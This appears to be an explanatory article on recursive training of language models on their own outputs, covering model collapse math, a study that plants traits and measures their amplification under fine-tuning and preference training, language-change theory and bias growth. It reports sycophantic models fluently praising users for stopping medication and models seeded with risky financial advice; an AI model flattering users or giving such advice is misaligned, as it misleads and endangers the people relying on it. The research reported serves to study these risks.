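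The mathematical argument uses linear regression. Each model fits a line to data, and the next model's data are points on that line plus fresh random noise. If c is the error of the first model, which learns from real data, then after n generations

error when replacing data = c × n

error when keeping all data = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When batch number i arrives, it makes up 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the fitted line only 1/i as far. Squaring this gives the 1/i² term in the sum. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a dataset that grows just as fast but contains only text from the latest model. In that case, the error grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit.

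| Generation | Latest batch only | Growing, but all from the latest model | Original data and all batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1c | 1c | 1c |
| 10 | 10c | about 2.9c | 1.55c |
| 100 | 100c | about 5.2c | 1.63c |

The collapse result depends on discarding old data, whereas the bound applies only if the original data is always kept. The bound also assumes that each generation adds a batch of the same size and that the true relationship is linear, so random noise is the only source of error. It does not cover errors that every model in the chain tends to make.

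Keeping the data also worked less well for images of faces. The error still rose, though slowly, and the pictures lost details such as glasses. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) studied mixtures of original data and text from only the previous generation, and recommended using considerably less generated text than original text.

### Seven planted traits

A model's overall error can stay low while one of its habits gets stronger. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether this happens. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, like rounding a number that is already round. They gave models one of seven traits:

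- bliss, a mystical and gushing tone
- luck, a superstitious optimism
- hopelessness
- sycophancy, or eager agreement with whatever the user proposes
- misanthropy, a cynical view of human nature
- misalignment, which they seeded with risky financial advice
- pessimism about the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia

The researchers first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of the trait. This seeded model then wrote the training data for the next model, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions for the trait and for coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the trait score was at least 15 points higher than the seeded model's at any point from the fourth cycle on.

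The first of three training methods was supervised fine-tuning, in which each model learned to reproduce its predecessor's answers to everyday requests for advice. Each cycle started again from the initial model, so traits could pass from one cycle to the next only through the text of those answers. Traits mostly persisted or faded. The bliss trait stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and in one test traits lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

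The exceptions were fragile. Luck grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each cycle used 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, it faded almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues repeated some of the runs in which a trait had grown. When they kept the same seeded model but changed the random choices afterwards, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the seeded model, it grew in one of 170.

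That last figure overstates the fragility, because the retrained model often lacked the trait to begin with. For hopelessness, increasing the seed examples from 14 to 16 could raise the seeded model's score from about 5 to about 40. With the original seeded model, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 runs, and luck in none of 20.

The second method used free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate what happens when model-written text ends up on the web. It covered three traits and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Traits grew in 12 of 270 runs: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment.

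Growth usually made the text less coherent. One lucky model ended up producing mostly emojis, and a hopeless one repeated "I'm sorry". Roe and colleagues call this tradeoff a natural shield, since people would notice such a model. But their sycophantic models were an important exception, because they stayed fluent on the surface while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

### Why carrying weights forward matters

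The third method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same question. One answer is the chosen one and the other is rejected. Training increases this margin:

margin = log [p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)] − log [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)]

Here p is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave at the start of the cycle. The chosen answers came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected ones from the initial model. This simulates users who always prefer the newer model's answers.

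When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, the luck trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly did not grow. They rose somewhat with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, but stopped rising after the second cycle.

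The formula suggests why. At the start of each cycle, p equals p₀ and the margin is zero, even if the model already strongly prefers the chosen answers. Because the reference point moves with the model, each cycle pushes it further in the same direction. Suppose one cycle can raise a trait by 10 points. If the weights carry over, the trait is up by 10 points after the first cycle, 20 after the second and 30 after the third, whereas it is up by only 10 after each cycle if every cycle starts from the initial model.

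By contrast, imitation does not on average move a model in any particular direction, because a model that trains on a large random sample of its own text is already the best fit to that text. Roe and colleagues tested this by carrying the weights forward in the document experiment, with no preferences involved, and found no clear growth.

| Training signal | Each cycle restarts from the initial model | Weights carry forward |
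|---|---|---|
| Imitate the predecessor's text | Traits mostly persist or fade | No clear growth in one test with documents |
| Prefer the predecessor's answers | Mostly no growth | Traits grow |

A habit therefore seems to grow reliably only when there is a consistent preference and each generation continues training from the previous one's weights. OpenAI's book summarizer met both conditions when it developed its "[X] reflects" habit, and restarting from a supervised model was the remedy there too.

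Roe and colleagues advise limiting how many rounds of preference training build on each other. Their evidence comes from a single model with 4 billion parameters and at most a few hundred pairs per cycle. The supervised tests used models with up to 70 billion parameters, but also small datasets. No person rated any answers. A small model judged answers to 12 questions per trait, and it could miss subtle changes. The experiment shows what could happen if users' feedback always favored these traits, but it didn't test whether real users prefer them.

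### Which features of language survive

Research on how human languages change offers a theory of what persists when a model is repeatedly fine-tuned on its own outputs. In iterated learning, each person learns a language from the previous learner's output and then produces examples for the next. In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish proved that a chain of idealized learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule converges to the learners' prior, meaning what they expected before they saw any data, regardless of the language it started from.

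Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, applied this theory to two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each of ten generations, they had the latest model generate 50,000 passages, then trained the original model on those passages to produce the next model. They predicted that rare forms would disappear first, irregular forms would become regular, and context-dependent expressions would disappear before basic sentence patterns.

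In LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted 8.7. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, but the much more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Mistral behaved similarly.

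The theory also predicts that the consistency with which sentences of similar meaning have similar structures will first rise and then fall, which distinguishes it from a general account of decay. Consistency should rise as learners drop exceptions, then fall because nothing requires the language to stay useful for communication. Guo and colleagues found that it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

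The early rise in consistency might have come from removing noise in the original text. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues also began with artificial text that was already completely regular. Consistency still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is weaker support than the main result. They also describe the link between training a network and Bayesian learning as a correspondence rather than something they have proved.

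The theory fits the results for planted traits quite well. An ordinary model has no strong leaning towards mystical bliss, so a chain that keeps restarting from it should gradually lose the trait. More data per generation should slow the loss, and traits did last longer when each generation used more answers. If the initial model already has a bias, the chain should move towards it instead.

### Biases the model already has

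Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 American political news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then trained ten further generations, each on the previous model's continuations of the same articles, and used a trained classifier to measure the political leaning of the generated text.

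Before any fine-tuning, the classifier rated 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced articles raised this to 53.7%, and training on generated text raised it to 67.6% by the sixth generation. The text also deteriorated. The tenth generation of one article mostly repeated "the president", so the classifier's ratings of late generations mean little. Wang and colleagues always used the model's most likely continuation, which encourages repetition.

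Bringing back a random 10% of the real articles in each round largely prevented the collapse and reduced the bias, leaving 41.9% of articles right-leaning at the end. Keeping all earlier data worked about as well. Wang and colleagues then started again with articles from centrist outlets only. Bringing back real articles still prevented collapse, but the share of centrist output grew from 72.9% to 88.2%.

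They conclude that bias can grow even when a model doesn't collapse. The results support this, but "amplification" may be the wrong word for the second experiment. All the real articles in that experiment came from centrist outlets, so the model was moving closer to its training data rather than past it. Real data keep a model close to whatever they contain, including any slant.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on short human-written biographies, then on biographies it wrote itself. Their main measure was a gap score that rises when the model recognizes an occupation more reliably for one gender than for the other. The score was 13.2 after training on the human text.

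| How the model wrote the biographies | Start of each generation | Highest gap | Gap after five generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued real openings | previous weights | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued real openings | model trained on human text | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Followed three real examples | previous weights | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Followed three real examples | model trained on human text | 19.7 | 18.9 |

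The gap grew in all four versions, at least for a while. When the model continued real openings, one generation raised it to between 15.8 and 17.5 with almost no change in general knowledge, so a developer who watched only ordinary test scores would have missed it. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, improved over the generations, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each generation's own training text, which may only have become more predictable.

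Restarting helped less here than it did with preference training. It slowed the gap's growth in one version, but in the other the restarted model ended with a larger gap than the model with carried-over weights. The gap with carried-over weights may have shrunk partly because the model was failing altogether. Its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test had fallen to 24.6%, about chance.

These increases don't contradict the mostly reassuring results for planted traits. The biases were present from the start, as the theory of iterated learning requires. The increases were also modest, and a test that counts only rises of at least 15 points out of 100 might miss a change of similar size.

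### Choosing which outputs to keep

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) treats selecting data as a standard stage between generating it and training on it. Selection can add information that the model's text doesn't contain.

Suppose a checker passes correct answers at a rate u and wrong ones at a rate v. Among the answers that pass,

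odds of being correct = odds before × u / v

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and a checker passes 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. About 82% of the answers that pass are then correct. If the next model, fine-tuned on those answers, is also correct 82% of the time and the checker does equally well, about 93% of the answers that pass the next round are correct. A filter that keeps answers at random passes correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so it doesn't change the proportion that are correct. A checker that is more likely to pass wrong answers, perhaps because they are more persuasive, makes each generation worse.

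In one version of Guo and colleagues' experiment, a larger model scored the passages by how well they supported tasks such as answering questions, and the best 70% became training data. Consistency between meaning and structure was 0.48 after ten generations, above its starting value. Keeping a random 70% gave 0.33, about the same as keeping everything. A scorer from a different model family gave 0.47, so the benefit didn't depend on using a scorer from the same family as the trained model. Irregular verbs still became more regular when passages were selected by score, but more slowly.

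People also select when they publish the best of several drafts or click on the answer they like. This can help maintain quality, as selecting good pictures did in earlier research on image generators that Wang and colleagues describe. But the formula applies to any trait people favour. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering, and people are one and a half times as likely to keep a flattering answer as a plain one. If each new model reproduces the mix it trains on, 46% of answers will be flattering after five rounds and 87% after ten.

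Restarting from the initial model would not reliably prevent this, because the selected text carries the trait forward. Imperfect copying might slow it down. Roe and colleagues did not select answers for the trait in their supervised runs, so their results don't show which effect would be stronger.
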